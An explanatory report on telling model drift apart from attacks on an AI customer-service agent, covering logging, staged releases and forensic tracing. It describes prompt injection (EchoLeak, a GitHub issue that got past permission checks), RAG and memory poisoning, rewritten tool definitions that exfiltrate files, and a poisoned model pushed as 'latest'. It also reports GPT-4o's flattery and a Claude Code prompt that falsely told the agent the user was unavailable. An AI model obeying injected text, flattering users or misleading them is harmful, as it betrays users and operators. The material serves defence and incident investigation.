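| Application code | commit 7c1e9a |
| Host | provider's own API |
| Model requested | model-a |
| Model returned | model-a-2026-10-05 on all four calls |
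| System prompt | refund-agent, hash 9f2c41 |
| Harness | version 3.8.1, temperature 1, medium effort, limit of 4,000 tokens |
| Shop's filters | card-number mask, version 12 |
| Provider's filters | version not disclosed; no refusals; fallback off |
| Index | build of 9 November, embedding model embed-b-2 |
| Documents retrieved | refund-policy, passage 4, hash 51d0be; courier-faq, passage 2, hash c8e713 |
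| Tool definitions | order lookup, hash a87f03; refund, hash 3be6d2 |

The shop requested an alias, so only the returned name identifies the snapshot. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing agents, records both the requested and returned names for this reason. The shop should log the returned name for every call, since a fallback model may take over during a conversation. If a provider reveals only a version name, the manifests in *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) pair it with the date of use. The shop can compare that date with later announcements, though the date doesn't identify the weights.

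A hash changes if even one character of the text does, whereas a name or version number changes only if someone updates it. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for software logs, has fields for a prompt's name and for each retrieved document's identifier and relevance score, but none for hashes. If someone rewrote a refund policy and kept its identifier, a log with only those fields would not show the edit.

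A hash can't show how the text changed, so the shop also has to keep one copy of each version of its prompts, documents and tool definitions. This takes much less space than saving the full text with every model call. If the system prompt and tool definitions total 20 kilobytes, storing them with each of the day's 20,000 calls would take 400 megabytes, while storing a 32-byte hash with each call takes 0.64 megabytes.

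If the harness inserts the customer's name into the prompt, the finished text will have a different hash in every conversation, so the shop should hash the template and log the inserted values separately. It should also hash the tool definitions the model received, because a stored tool list may be older than the one on the server.

Narayanan and Nagaraj would also check the prompt's hash against a registry of approved prompts at every run, and suspend the agent if it doesn't match. This would catch an edit that bypassed the registry, but not one by an insider who can change the registry too. They also want logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and that the risk team can read independently of the business line.

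Even with a complete manifest, the shop may not be able to replay a conversation exactly. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an exact replay may also require details such as how the server batched its requests, which an API customer can't see.

### What an investigator needs

The manifest identifies the components, but an investigator also has to know what happened in the conversation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group possible causes into system factors (such as training data or the prompt), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors. By cognitive errors they mean observable mistakes, such as overlooking an instruction, and they don't assume that agents think like people. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs three kinds of information:

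- Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, and any reasoning the model wrote.
- System documentation includes exact versions, settings and a change log. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the system to rerun the incident.
- Tool information includes the tool's version, the instructions the agent received, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the call. At the shop, this could establish whether the courier had already marked a parcel as lost when the agent paid the refund.

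Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's safeguards had failed to stop the malicious input and the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning might help, although it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

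Often the information needed to trace a cause exists, but outsiders can't get it. Public incident databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, and developers have little incentive to publish what they find. Companies are also unsure what legal liability a detailed report might create. Other details are never logged. Screenshots from an agent's browser, for example, may not show that the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

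OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording system instructions, messages and tool definitions opt-in. After an incident, an operator that accepted the defaults may have the model's name and the number of tokens, but none of that content.

Ezell and colleagues make plausible but untested recommendations. They applied their framework to EchoLeak without the private records and didn't measure whether such records help investigators find causes.

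### Privacy and retention

The same logs contain customers' addresses, purchases and complaints. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Thirty days can be too short, since the audit of Claude Code sessions that Ben Vanik supplied compared January and February with March, which would have been impossible with 30-day logs. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest that banks keep full records, including the agent's reasoning, typically for seven years.

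Storing hashes instead of full text reduces the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that by default stores only hashes of prompts and responses. This works well for the shop's own documents, because the shop keeps the originals. But if a fraudster has found a wording that gets undeserved refunds, the wording itself is the evidence, and nobody can read it from a hash. Hashing also doesn't fully protect privacy, since anyone can hash every possible order number and look for a match.

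The shop could keep its manifests for years and its conversation text for a few months, and suspend deletion when an alarm goes off. Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping records longer during investigations and for agents in riskier roles, such as those with access to accounts for online purchases. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report that the digital bank Nubank logs every tool call but masks sensitive fields and restricts who can read the logs.

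### Releasing a change in stages

The shop can also make its records easier to interpret by controlling when its components change. It should first pin whatever it can, including the model snapshot, the index build and the definitions of outside tools. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also lists permissions and approval policies among the things an operator may need to pin for each release.

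Next, the shop runs the probe set on the new version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends doing this after any change to the model, prompt templates or retrieval ranking, and after major updates to the documents. If the team keeps rewriting a prompt until it passes the same 300 requests, a pass may mean only that the prompt suits those requests. Lonkar's *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes freezing the new version before drawing fresh test cases. Lonkar tested the statistics only in simulation.

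Engineers then run a canary release, which sends a small, random share of customers to the new version. Both versions serve customers on the same days, so a bad batch of kettles affects both and can't explain a difference between them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending the new version 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours.

Over two days, 5% of the shop's traffic is only 200 conversations, in which the old version would grant about 8 refunds. A new version with a 9% refund rate would grant about 18, which is very unlikely to be chance. But a version with a 5% refund rate, the edge of the shop's limit, would grant about 10, too close to 8 to tell the two versions apart. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take more than a month at 5% of traffic, or about a week with customers split evenly between the versions. The shop should therefore widen the release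 in steps and keep comparing. Nubank starts new variants at 1%, but it has more than 100 million users. For the shop, 1% of traffic is 20 conversations a day.

If the new version does worse, the shop rolls back to the old one. Lonkar notes that a rollback can't undo actions outside the system, such as refunds already paid. With the canary at 5% of traffic, a version with a 9% refund rate would cause about 5 extra refunds a day, instead of 100 at full traffic. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a production assistant whose operators first replayed requests through the new system while the old one still answered users. They also log the assistant's components separately so that they can roll back only the faulty one.

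Canary releases are standard in ordinary software, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on them for models under drift. Nubank's experience is encouraging, since customer satisfaction rose in all five of its uses and versions that did better in offline tests generally did better with customers. However, its trials compared versions of the agents, so they don't show whether staged release works better than other ways of releasing them.

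### Why one component at a time

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. Testing each change separately against the old version can miss such effects. The shop should add changes one at a time, keep the earlier ones in place, and test the whole agent after each addition.

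*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends that teams upgrading a model test the new one with the existing prompts first, and change the prompts only once those results are stable. This advice comes from practice, not from an experiment.

Nubank's move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 shows the benefit of being able to trace a cause. GPT-4.1 had looked up customer data before replying without being told to, but GPT-5 did so only when the prompt told it to. Adding one instruction restored the lookups. Gupta and colleagues also say that a change to one step of a routine doesn't require retesting the entire prompt. Skipping the full retest is risky, because the length limits in Claude Code's prompt did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

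Some upgrades seem to require two changes at once. For example, a shop whose harness forces the model to look up orders has to change that harness when it moves from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. It can still separate the effects of the two changes by first letting Opus 5 decide when to look up an order, measuring the effect, and then switching models.

### Compatibility gates

Chishti and colleagues combine their production contracts with a compatibility gate and a test suite grouped by risk. The suite scores each group of tests separately, and the gate blocks the update if any group does not meet the contract. The team can then change the prompt or workflow, or switch to a fallback, and test again.

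A manual trial used 25 prompts on seven Claude models, with three to five runs per prompt. Database and login functions stayed mostly stable between models, but structured output changed more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra metadata, which could break a program that reads it. The trial supports scoring risks separately, but it doesn't show how many bad updates a release gate would stop in a working system.

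Small test groups also make a gate unreliable. Suppose the contract requires a pass rate above 95% and a group has 25 tests, so a model can fail only one. A model whose true pass rate is 96% would be blocked about 26% of the time, while one at 90% would pass the gate about 27% of the time.

Other researchers have tested gates by planting faults. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a gate rejected support-ticket prompts from which the researchers had removed key safety constraints. It also rejected a subtler change that lowered the policy score on one set of 60 tickets by 2 percentage points, or about one ticket. A gate that strict may block harmless updates too. The gate in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a case study of agents that control a physical body, stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 sound ones. Because the researchers chose the faults, neither result shows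 how well a gate would handle a provider's ordinary updates.

A release check can block an update only if the operator can refuse it. When a provider points a model alias to a new version or changes a filter, the change is already live for customers before the operator can test it, so a failed test can only trigger a fallback.

### The costs of staying pinned

A pinned model is available only until its provider retires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to the model fail after retirement. The shop's month-long comparison would take more than half of the 60 days, so the shop should start testing a successor before the notice arrives.

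An operator who responds to a dated snapshot's shutdown by switching to its alias, the same name without the date, could end up with a model it has never tested. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would survive the shutdown of its dated snapshot on 11 December 2026, and which model it would then point to.

Pinning also delays security improvements. OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses "legacy" for models and endpoints that no longer receive updates, and Anthropic uses the word similarly. A shop that stays on Opus 5 doesn't get Opus 5.5's stronger resistance to prompt injection, though it may still receive filter updates. If an upgrade fixes a serious weakness, the shop may reasonably shorten the canary period and, until it has more data, lower the refund ceiling in its code.

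### Suspending an agent when its model changes

Narayanan and Nagaraj, writing in July 2026 about financial institutions, propose a much stricter rule. When a provider releases a new version of an agent's model, the institution must immediately suspend the agent and discard the baseline for its reasoning. The agent can return only after passing full validation, which for the riskiest tier includes at least 500 samples of its reasoning. Agents in the two riskiest tiers get no exemptions.

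The researchers' reason for the suspension rule is that the old baseline may no longer apply, so a monitor that kept using it could raise false alarms or give false reassurance. They haven't tested the rule. Their simulation uses 17 invented agents and synthetic data to test how failures spread between agents and whether a monitor detects drift they injected.

If each validation under this rule took two days, the ten releases behind DeepSeek's alias would have kept an agent offline for about 20 days in nineteen months. The institution would also have missed Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025, because it learns of changes by checking the provider's version numbers, and those faults involved no new version.

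An operator with a pinned snapshot can validate the new version while the old one keeps working, so it has little need to suspend the agent. If the model has already changed, a partial restriction may be enough. The shop could let the agent keep answering customers but have a person approve its 80 or so daily refunds, which would take four hours a day at three minutes each. This would limit losses from bad refunds, but the agent could still give customers wrong advice or disclose an address. A bank has a stronger case for full suspension if its agent can place trades faster than anyone can review them.

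## Why routine changes are read as intrusions, and intrusions as routine

A team with complete records can still blame the wrong cause, because people usually form a theory before anyone reads them. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, describes how its engineers mistook a routine database change for an attack (Cloudflare, 2025). The fault was in a machine-learning filter rather than an agent, but few companies have documented such a mistake so fully.

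At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database, and one query began to return duplicate rows. The results went into a file of traits that a model uses to judge whether a visitor is a bot. The file grew past a fixed limit, the software that read it crashed, and visitors to customers' sites got error pages. The engineers first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a network with traffic.

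The failures came and went, which Cloudflare calls very unusual for an internal error. The query rebuilt the file every five minutes. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, and this led some of the team to think an attacker was targeting both. Recent attacks made that theory more believable. Cloudflare had publicly reported blocking floods of 5.6 and 7.3 terabits per second, according to a column in SC Media. Manual investigation began at 11:32, and by 13:37 the team was confident that the file was to blame. Cloudflare doesn't say how much of that time the team spent on the attack theory.

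Routine changes can make an agent fail intermittently. A canary release or a half-finished re-embedding job affects only some requests, so rolling out a change in stages, which limits the damage from a fault, can also make the fault look deliberate.

### Symptoms that fit either cause

An agent may ignore its instructions because it followed instructions in third-party text, or because its harness dropped part of the conversation, as Claude Code's did in spring 2026. An odd tool call may come from an injected command or a reworded tool description. In August 2025, a serving fault caused Claude to sometimes produce Thai greetings, which could have looked like tampering to anyone who didn't know about the fault. The resemblance to attacks is an interpretation, since the complaints that Anthropic describes were about quality, not intruders.

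Text that seems to have leaked is especially alarming. Zhang and colleagues imagine two users who both ask, "What is my recent project status?" If the system stores answers by question but not by user, the second user may get the first one's answer. Similarly, one of the shop's customers might see another's address. The shop would have to treat this as a privacy breach even though nobody had stolen the data.

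Providers also insert their own instructions. ironblue's *Claude Code CLI System Prompt* reproduces text telling the model that tool results may include system reminders unrelated to the tool, and that they may also contain prompt injection, which the model should flag. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar instruction in a tool result therefore can't tell from its position whether the provider or an attacker put it there.

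A model can make this mistake too. *Claude Extension Safety Rule Bug*, a bug report by the user dwillitzer, describes Claude's browser extension treating prompts the user had saved in its settings as injection attacks and rejecting them.

### What users have mistaken for an attack

The clearest case with an agent comes from GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. In March 2026 a colleague of the developer Zach Manson asked GitHub's Copilot agent to correct a typo in one of Manson's pull requests (proposed code changes). Copilot also added a line promoting the app Raycast. According to the technology site TechSpot, Manson first suspected corrupted training data, a prompt injection experiment or a stunt by Raycast's makers. A search then found nearly identical messages in more than 11,000 pull requests.

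The text was one of GitHub's own product "tips". Copilot had long added them to pull requests it created. They became a problem when GitHub let users call Copilot into any pull request, including ones written by other people. GitHub's explanations differ slightly, but neither involves an attacker. In a statement quoted by Windows Latest (2026), GitHub blamed a "programming logic issue", while a product manager said it was a misjudgment to let Copilot change pull requests that people had written.

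The evidence is much weaker in *Users Report Claude Inserting Unexplained Injection Prompts Mid-Conversation*, an unsigned AI Productivity article from May 2026. It says that some users saw text resembling system instructions at the end of Claude's replies. The article calls this prompt injection, but also suggests that it could have been a leaked system prompt, text from a tool workflow or a formatting bug. Anthropic had not commented by 26 May, so the prompt injection label may or may not be a misreading.

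Users can also know that the provider made a change and still see it as hostile. UX Magazine's *the long conversation problem* uses the term "surveillance instructions" for the reminders that Anthropic inserted into long conversations, after which Claude's personality seemed to change.

These cases show that the mistake happens, but there is little evidence of how often. Zhang and colleagues expect some alerts to be false positives but give no rate, and none of the incident reports here includes a count of suspected attacks that turned out to be routine changes. Published cases are also a poor sample, because a team that suspects an intruder for 20 minutes and then finds a bad prompt edit has little reason to write about it.

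### An empty change log

When the shop's refund rate jumps, its engineers will check their own deployments first. If they find none, an intruder may seem more likely, although the deployment log covers only the shop's own changes. Y-Agent's *Transparency & Trust* describes how Claude Code adds 4,000–6,000 tokens of system prompt before the model reads a user's message. Claude Code also fetches feature flags, which are remote settings that can change the agent's behaviour without a new installation.

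Such settings can differ between machines. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, found a section in Claude Code's prompt that told the agent not to ask permission before doing ordinary work and falsely said the user wasn't available to answer questions. The section was active on Milco's personal machine but apparently not on a work account, where the agent denied, perhaps correctly, having it. Two colleagues who compared these machines without knowing about the setting could reasonably suspect that someone had tampered with one of them.

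A fault that affects only some users can look targeted for the same reason. If the sticky routing of August 2025 had caused bad answers for the shop's largest customer and almost nobody else, a security team might have suspected an attacker with a grudge.

### Alerts built to find attackers

Security monitors look for signs of attack, so when a harmless change produces those signs, the monitors label it a threat before the team sees it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate complex instruction may be indistinguishable from a malicious one.

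*AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) includes 1,500 "hard negatives", harmless agent runs that look like attacks. The language model that Pinjari used to screen the data mistook them for attacks. A detector may do better if it follows what the agent does after reading suspicious text. *DriftNet* (2026) reports that a detector that read the steps in order caught 98.5% of attacks, compared with 57.9% for one that relied on surface features. It also raised fewer false alarms in every category. The paper's principle is that "injected text is not compromise; compliance is". If the shop's agent reads a hidden order to pay a refund and ignores it, someone has attempted an attack, but the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

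Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms in production, because attacks are much rarer there than in test data. About 44% of Pinjari's runs are successful attacks. Suppose a detector catches 98.5% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. On Pinjari's mix of runs, about 99% of its alerts would be correct. If two of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations were attacks, the detector would raise about 22 alerts a day, and only two would be real.

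### What a suspicious symptom is worth

The same reasoning applies to a change in the agent's overall behaviour. Suppose routine causes outnumber attacks 50 to 1, and a symptom such as ignored instructions is twice as likely under attack. Both numbers are invented. Out of 5,100 changes in behaviour, 5,000 would then be routine and 100 would be attacks. If the symptom appears in 10% of the routine cases and 20% of the attacks, it appears 500 times for routine reasons and 20 times because of an attack. The probability of an attack, given the symptom, is

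20 / (20 + 500) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. The symptom has doubled the odds of an attack, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25, but the routine explanation is still far more likely. To make the two equally likely, the symptom would have to be 50 times as common under attack.

A symptom can perfectly match an attack and still be weak evidence of one, if routine faults often look the same. People misread these cases when they ask only whether the symptom matches an attack.

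Even at a probability of 4%, the symptom is worth checking. If an undetected attack would cost the shop $100,000, the expected loss is about $4,000, well above the cost of a few hours of checking. That expected loss probably doesn't justify shutting down the agent for a week.

The starting ratio of 50 to 1 could be badly wrong. During an active campaign against similar shops, routine causes might outnumber attacks by only 5 to 1, and the same symptom would then imply a 29% chance of attack. Cloudflare's engineers had good reason to consider an attack, given what their network had recently faced, but they mistakenly read a coincidence as confirmation.

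The risk of an attack also depends on how exposed the agent is to outsiders. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* describes an agent that reads issues, which are public comments where anyone can report a software problem. A flaw let an outsider with a fake bot account get past the agent's permission checks, and prompt injection could then give the attacker write access to the code. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days. For an agent like that, 50 to 1 would greatly understate the risk. The shop's agent also reads messages from strangers all day and can pay them money, so the shop should assume a higher risk than a company whose agent only summarises staff memos. Either estimate is a starting point that further evidence can raise or lower a great deal.

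### When "the model was updated" ends the inquiry

The opposite mistake is to find a routine change and stop looking. An agent has so many parts that someone who looks for a recent change will usually find one. If changes to the shop's model, prompt, filters, index and tools happen at random and average three a week in total, about 72% of three-day periods contain at least one. An update shortly before the refund rate rose is therefore weak evidence that the update caused the rise.

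"The model was updated" is an even weaker explanation if nobody has checked. Chauvin and colleagues monitored endpoints hourly and found that the average endpoint had slightly less than one large change a year, or less than a 2% chance of one in any week. Their test missed smaller changes, so the total rate of changes is higher, but attributing drift to an unannounced model update still requires evidence, as it would for any other cause.

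Attacks sometimes arrive as routine updates. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical intruder who steals the password to a company's model store and publishes a poisoned model under the label "latest". The agent installs it at the next restart, and the log shows an ordinary new version. A personal blog post by ppb1701, in *Do Not Blow Your Cover*, reports a real case with a software library. Malicious versions of axios, which many programs use to send web requests, appeared under the ordinary version numbers 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. They coincided with an unrelated leak of Claude Code's source code, which anyone investigating odd behaviour could easily have blamed by mistake.

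Other attacks work slowly enough to resemble gradual drift. *AgentLAB* (2026) tests attacks that use small hints spread across product descriptions to gradually make a shopping agent favour a brand when it was told to find low prices. Attackers can also plant bad habits in an agent's memory, where they outlast the conversation. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes the attacker's aim as "persistent behavioral drift". Researchers at Cisco poisoned Claude Code's memory, and the effects survived reboots and reached every project. Anthropic fixed the weakness by changing the system prompt, a routine change that could itself alter the agent's behaviour.

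Closing cases too early also distorts the base rate. Suppose the shop has had 250 routine changes and 10 attacks, a ratio of 25 to 1, but its staff recorded half the attacks as model updates. Its records would show 255 routine changes and 5 attacks, or 51 to 1. The next investigator would then have a stronger reason to assume nothing was wrong.

### The suspicion that the provider did it on purpose

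Users who rule out an outside attacker often suspect the provider of making the model worse to save money. Uneven faults, such as those in Claude Code in spring 2026, encourage this suspicion because secretly rationing computing power might produce much the same pattern. The faults Anthropic has described explain many of the complaints without any such motive, but that explanation comes from the company they suspect.

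Providers sometimes change a model's behaviour deliberately without telling the user at the time, so a suspected hidden change can't be dismissed on the grounds that no provider would make one. Fable 5 had a hidden filter for frontier AI development, although the filter was narrow and Anthropic dropped the secrecy after a day.

Another example, from June 2026, involves Claude Code. The security company Malwarebytes reports that a developer known as Thereallo found the program subtly altering the line "Today's date is 2026-06-30." depending on the user's time zone and the address it sent requests to. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, records the allegation that the changes identified users in China or behind Chinese proxies. The security firm Penligent describes them as a covert channel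 that put machine-readable signals into the text sent to the model.

Many people called the marker a "backdoor". Penligent objects that the word can imply remote control or file theft, which nobody had demonstrated. The marker was deliberate and undisclosed, but it was apparently meant to identify users, not to give them worse answers.

A weaker source, ModemGuides' *Claude Code Leak*, reports that the leaked source code contained a switch for adding fake tool definitions to the prompt, to spoil the data of anyone recording Claude's traffic to train a rival model. If the switch were ever on for an honest customer, the provider's deliberate change might make that customer's agent try to call tools that don't exist.

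The suspicion that a provider has made an undisclosed change is therefore reasonable, and sometimes correct. The claim that the provider secretly lowered quality to cut costs needs separate evidence. Claude Code's lower default effort isn't evidence of this, because Anthropic announced the change and gave speed as the reason.

### Security threat or dependency?

A team usually has to decide who investigates before it knows the cause. Zhang and colleagues include model drift among 14 categories of threat that security staff should monitor, even when a vendor's update or a faulty index refresh causes it. They argue mainly that because agents take actions, drift changes their decisions as well as their text. An adversary can also cause drift through feedback, documents or configuration, and monitoring that excluded drift would miss those attacks.

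Chishti and colleagues treat drift as a problem of managing dependencies, the outside software a product relies on. With an ordinary software library, a company chooses a version, tests it and decides when to adopt the next one. The provider of a hosted model can change it without giving the company that choice, and they propose restoring the choice through contracts, tests and release gates. They argue that "detection alone is not governance", because someone still has to decide which changes matter to the application and what to do about them. After a security alert, for example, the shop still has to decide whether a 5% refund rate is acceptable.

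The disagreement is harder to follow because the sources use the word "drift" differently. Pinjari and *DriftNet* use it for agents that attackers have hijacked, while Chishti and colleagues reserve it for unintended changes. The two positions also overlap, since Chishti and colleagues cite security frameworks that list the AI supply chain as high-risk.

*MCPShield* (2026), a security tool for agents that use outside tool servers, asks a model to score how much a server's behaviour has changed, from 1 to 5, and can reject the server if the score is too high. Under its instructions, new domains or a different number of tools can be benign, but a change counts against the server if it contradicts the server's declared purpose or leads to risky actions.

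Some of the response is the same whether the cause is an attack or a routine change. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) applies one recovery method to agents misled by injections and to agents misled by vague goals. The shop would also have to review the extra refunds in either case.

Zhang and colleagues have the stronger case on what to monitor, because the shop can't know in advance which changes an attacker caused, but Chishti and colleagues are more convincing on who should respond first. With 50 routine changes for every attack, a security team that took every drift alarm would spend about 98% of its cases on routine changes, most of which the release engineers understand better. But release engineers want to restore service, and a quick rollback or index rebuild can destroy the evidence of an attack. The shop could let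 them respond first if they save the logs and the current versions before repairing anything, and call in security when the agent has acted against its purpose or nobody can account for the change.

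## Evidence that separates drift from an attack

The release engineers who respond first to an alarm need to know which findings point to an attack. A finding is informative if attacks produce it much more or much less often than routine changes do, but no single finding is reliable.

### Timing and spread

A change can't alter behaviour before it takes effect, so timing can rule out a possible cause. If the shop's refunds began to rise at 1 a.m. and the new index went live at 4 a.m., the index did not start the rise.

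A match in time between the rise in refunds and a component change is weaker evidence, because some component has usually changed recently. The match is stronger evidence if the shop can date the start of the rise precisely. If three changes a week happen at random times, about 10% of six-hour periods contain one, compared with 72% of three-day periods. The shop averages 83 conversations an hour, so its refunds would rise from about three an hour to seven or eight. A single hour is too noisy to date the rise, but six hours would be enough, with about 45 refunds instead of 20.

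An attacker can make an attack look like drift by acting on the day of a release. Planted text can also sit unused for weeks until a customer's question retrieves it, so the behaviour may change long after the attack.

How a change is spread across users and tasks helps separate drift from an attack, because a new model or prompt reaches every conversation, while an attacker usually wants one particular outcome. If 70 of the shop's 100 extra refunds go to six new accounts, it is reasonable to suspect fraud. If all 100 refunds go to 100 regular customers with late parcels, the agent is probably applying a different rule. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for a single document that dominates the search results in unrelated sessions. They would also flag a surge of five-star ratings from one region, or feedback that arrives at fixed intervals, which suggests a script.

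Routine changes such as sticky routing, canary releases and remote settings can affect only some users. An attack can also be broad, since an altered refund policy would affect everyone who asks about a late parcel. It therefore helps to check what the affected conversations have in common. A shared server or release group suggests a fault, while a shared phrase, document or bank account is reason to investigate a possible attack.

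### Benefit, origin and access

Behaviour that keeps favouring one party is suspicious, because a fault isn't designed to benefit anyone. Favouring customers is weak evidence of an attack at the shop, where every mistaken refund benefits a customer. The evidence is stronger if most of the refunded money goes to a few people.

Knowing who benefits from a change in an agent's behaviour doesn't establish who made the change. Copilot's messages promoted Raycast, but they were GitHub's own product tips. Some attackers only want to cause disruption, and nobody visibly gains from that.

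The origin of the content is often better evidence. An authorised change normally has a known author, an approval and a hash that matches the approved version. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging the source and age of each retrieved document, and the author of each entry in the agent's memory. For companies that host their own models, they recommend an alert whenever anything but the automated build system publishes a model file. They also recommend checking the file's cryptographic signature, which shows whether anyone has altered it since the build.

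A hash comparison shows whether a text has changed, but not why. The hashes may differ because a colleague corrected a typo directly in the live prompt. If they match, that proves only that the shop is running what someone approved.

Access records matter because an outsider who wants to edit the prompt must first get into the system that stores it. The warning signs Zhang and colleagues list include unauthorised writes to model files, programs that try to attach to the running model's memory, and unexpected changes to the setting for which model file to load.

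An engineer repairing an outage at 3 a.m. can leave similar traces, and an insider or someone using a stolen password may leave nothing unusual in the access records. Normal access records also can't rule out an attack through the index, because an attacker can plant text on a supplier's page without logging in to the shop's systems.

### Tracing an answer to a document

A failure that depends on one document or phrase is among the more useful signs of an attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Taught the Lie?* that a poisoned document, one planted to change an agent's answers, must both rank high enough in the search to reach the prompt and push the model towards the attacker's answer.

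Their method looks for both traces without access to the model's internals:

1. Sort the stored documents by their similarity to the customer's question, and divide them into groups the size of a normal search result.
2. Give the model one group at a time and check whether it repeats the wrong answer. Stop once enough groups have produced a different answer.
3. Score each document tested so far on its similarity to the question, its match in meaning and its influence on the wrong answer.
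4. Use a clustering algorithm to separate the high scorers from the rest, so that nobody has to choose a threshold.

The method identified poisoned texts with high accuracy in tests with 15 kinds of attack and seven datasets, one of which contained 16.7 million texts.

An attacker may plant several documents, and when an engineer removes one, another can take its place. The method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore repeats the search for each reported question until no poisoned text remains among the top results. Zhang, Xin and colleagues later found that this method fails when the attacker disguises the connection between the planted text and the answer.

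These traces show that a document is responsible for an answer, but not that someone planted it. The shop's genuine refund policy also ranks first for questions about late parcels and strongly influences the answers, as does the superseded 2024 policy if it is still in the index. The shop therefore still has to read the document and find out who changed it. A line addressed to AI agents on a page written for shoppers has far fewer innocent explanations than an outdated rule.

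*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) narrows the search to a few words within a document. The system logs the exact text that went into the prompt. After an alarm, it hides a suspect phrase, leaves the surrounding text in place and runs the request again. If the error disappears, it probably depended on that phrase. The shop could then delete one line from a supplier's page and keep the rest, which may include useful product details.

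One rerun isn't enough if the agent's behaviour varies between runs. If the agent refunds a request half the time, a single rerun has a 50% chance of producing no refund even if hiding the passage had no effect. Ten reruns without a refund would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The test can also miss a cause if two passages each support the same answer, because hiding one leaves the other in place. Cui and Liu exclude attacks on the model itself or on the servers, so failing to find a phrase that caused the behaviour doesn't rule those attacks out.

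### When a tool's definition changes

*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing agents' tools, explains why altered tool definitions can go unnoticed. Once a user has approved a tool, standard software for the Model Context Protocol typically doesn't recheck the full definition before each call. If the name and version stay the same, the user may not be asked to approve the tool again. In the paper's example, a tool still called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them.

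Comparing hashes of the definition would catch a rewritten description, but not new code behind the old description. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents that use the protocol, lists both, along with a tool whose address moves to an attacker's server. To detect these changes, the shop would have to record where its tools send data and regularly repeat a few test calls with known answers.

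Tool results can also contain traces of an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for unexpected fields, unusually long text and commands where the agent expects data. At the shop, a delivery status of "exception" may be confusing but is still a status, whereas an instruction to issue a refund does not belong in that field.

Honest developers also change tools without updating the version number, as when the refund tool switched from dollars to cents. The content of the change is usually a better guide. A routine update alters how a tool does its job, while an attack tends to give the agent a reason to do something else. *MCP-38* warns that an attacker can make this change in small steps, each too minor to raise an alarm. The shop should therefore compare a tool with the last version a person approved, as well as with yesterday's.

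### The usual marks, by component

The table gives typical patterns, and there are exceptions to all of them.

| Component | Usual mark of a routine change | Usual mark of an attack | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version name or provider notice; many unrelated tasks shift together | Odd behaviour only after a certain phrase; a model file from outside the build system | Restore the old snapshot and replay requests; for a self-hosted model, verify the signature and publisher |
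| Prompt | A reviewed edit whose wording explains the new behaviour | An edit that bypassed review and serves a narrow interest | Compare the live prompt with the approved hash, then trace the editor and the route |
| Filter | More refusals on one topic for all customers | Blocks that follow one planted text; a filter switched off without approval | Remove the text and replay; compare the shop's settings with the approved ones |
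| Index | A scheduled refresh that changes many documents; a return to outdated rules | One recently edited outside document that dominates certain questions and addresses the agent | Hide the passage and replay, then trace its author |
| Tool | A new version with release notes; errors or changed units in every call | New instructions unrelated to the tool's job; data going to a new address | Replay with the approved definition; confirm the change with the maker through a separate channel |

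The checks in the last column use replayed requests to identify which component changed the behaviour, and records of who made and approved the change to help establish whether it was legitimate.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

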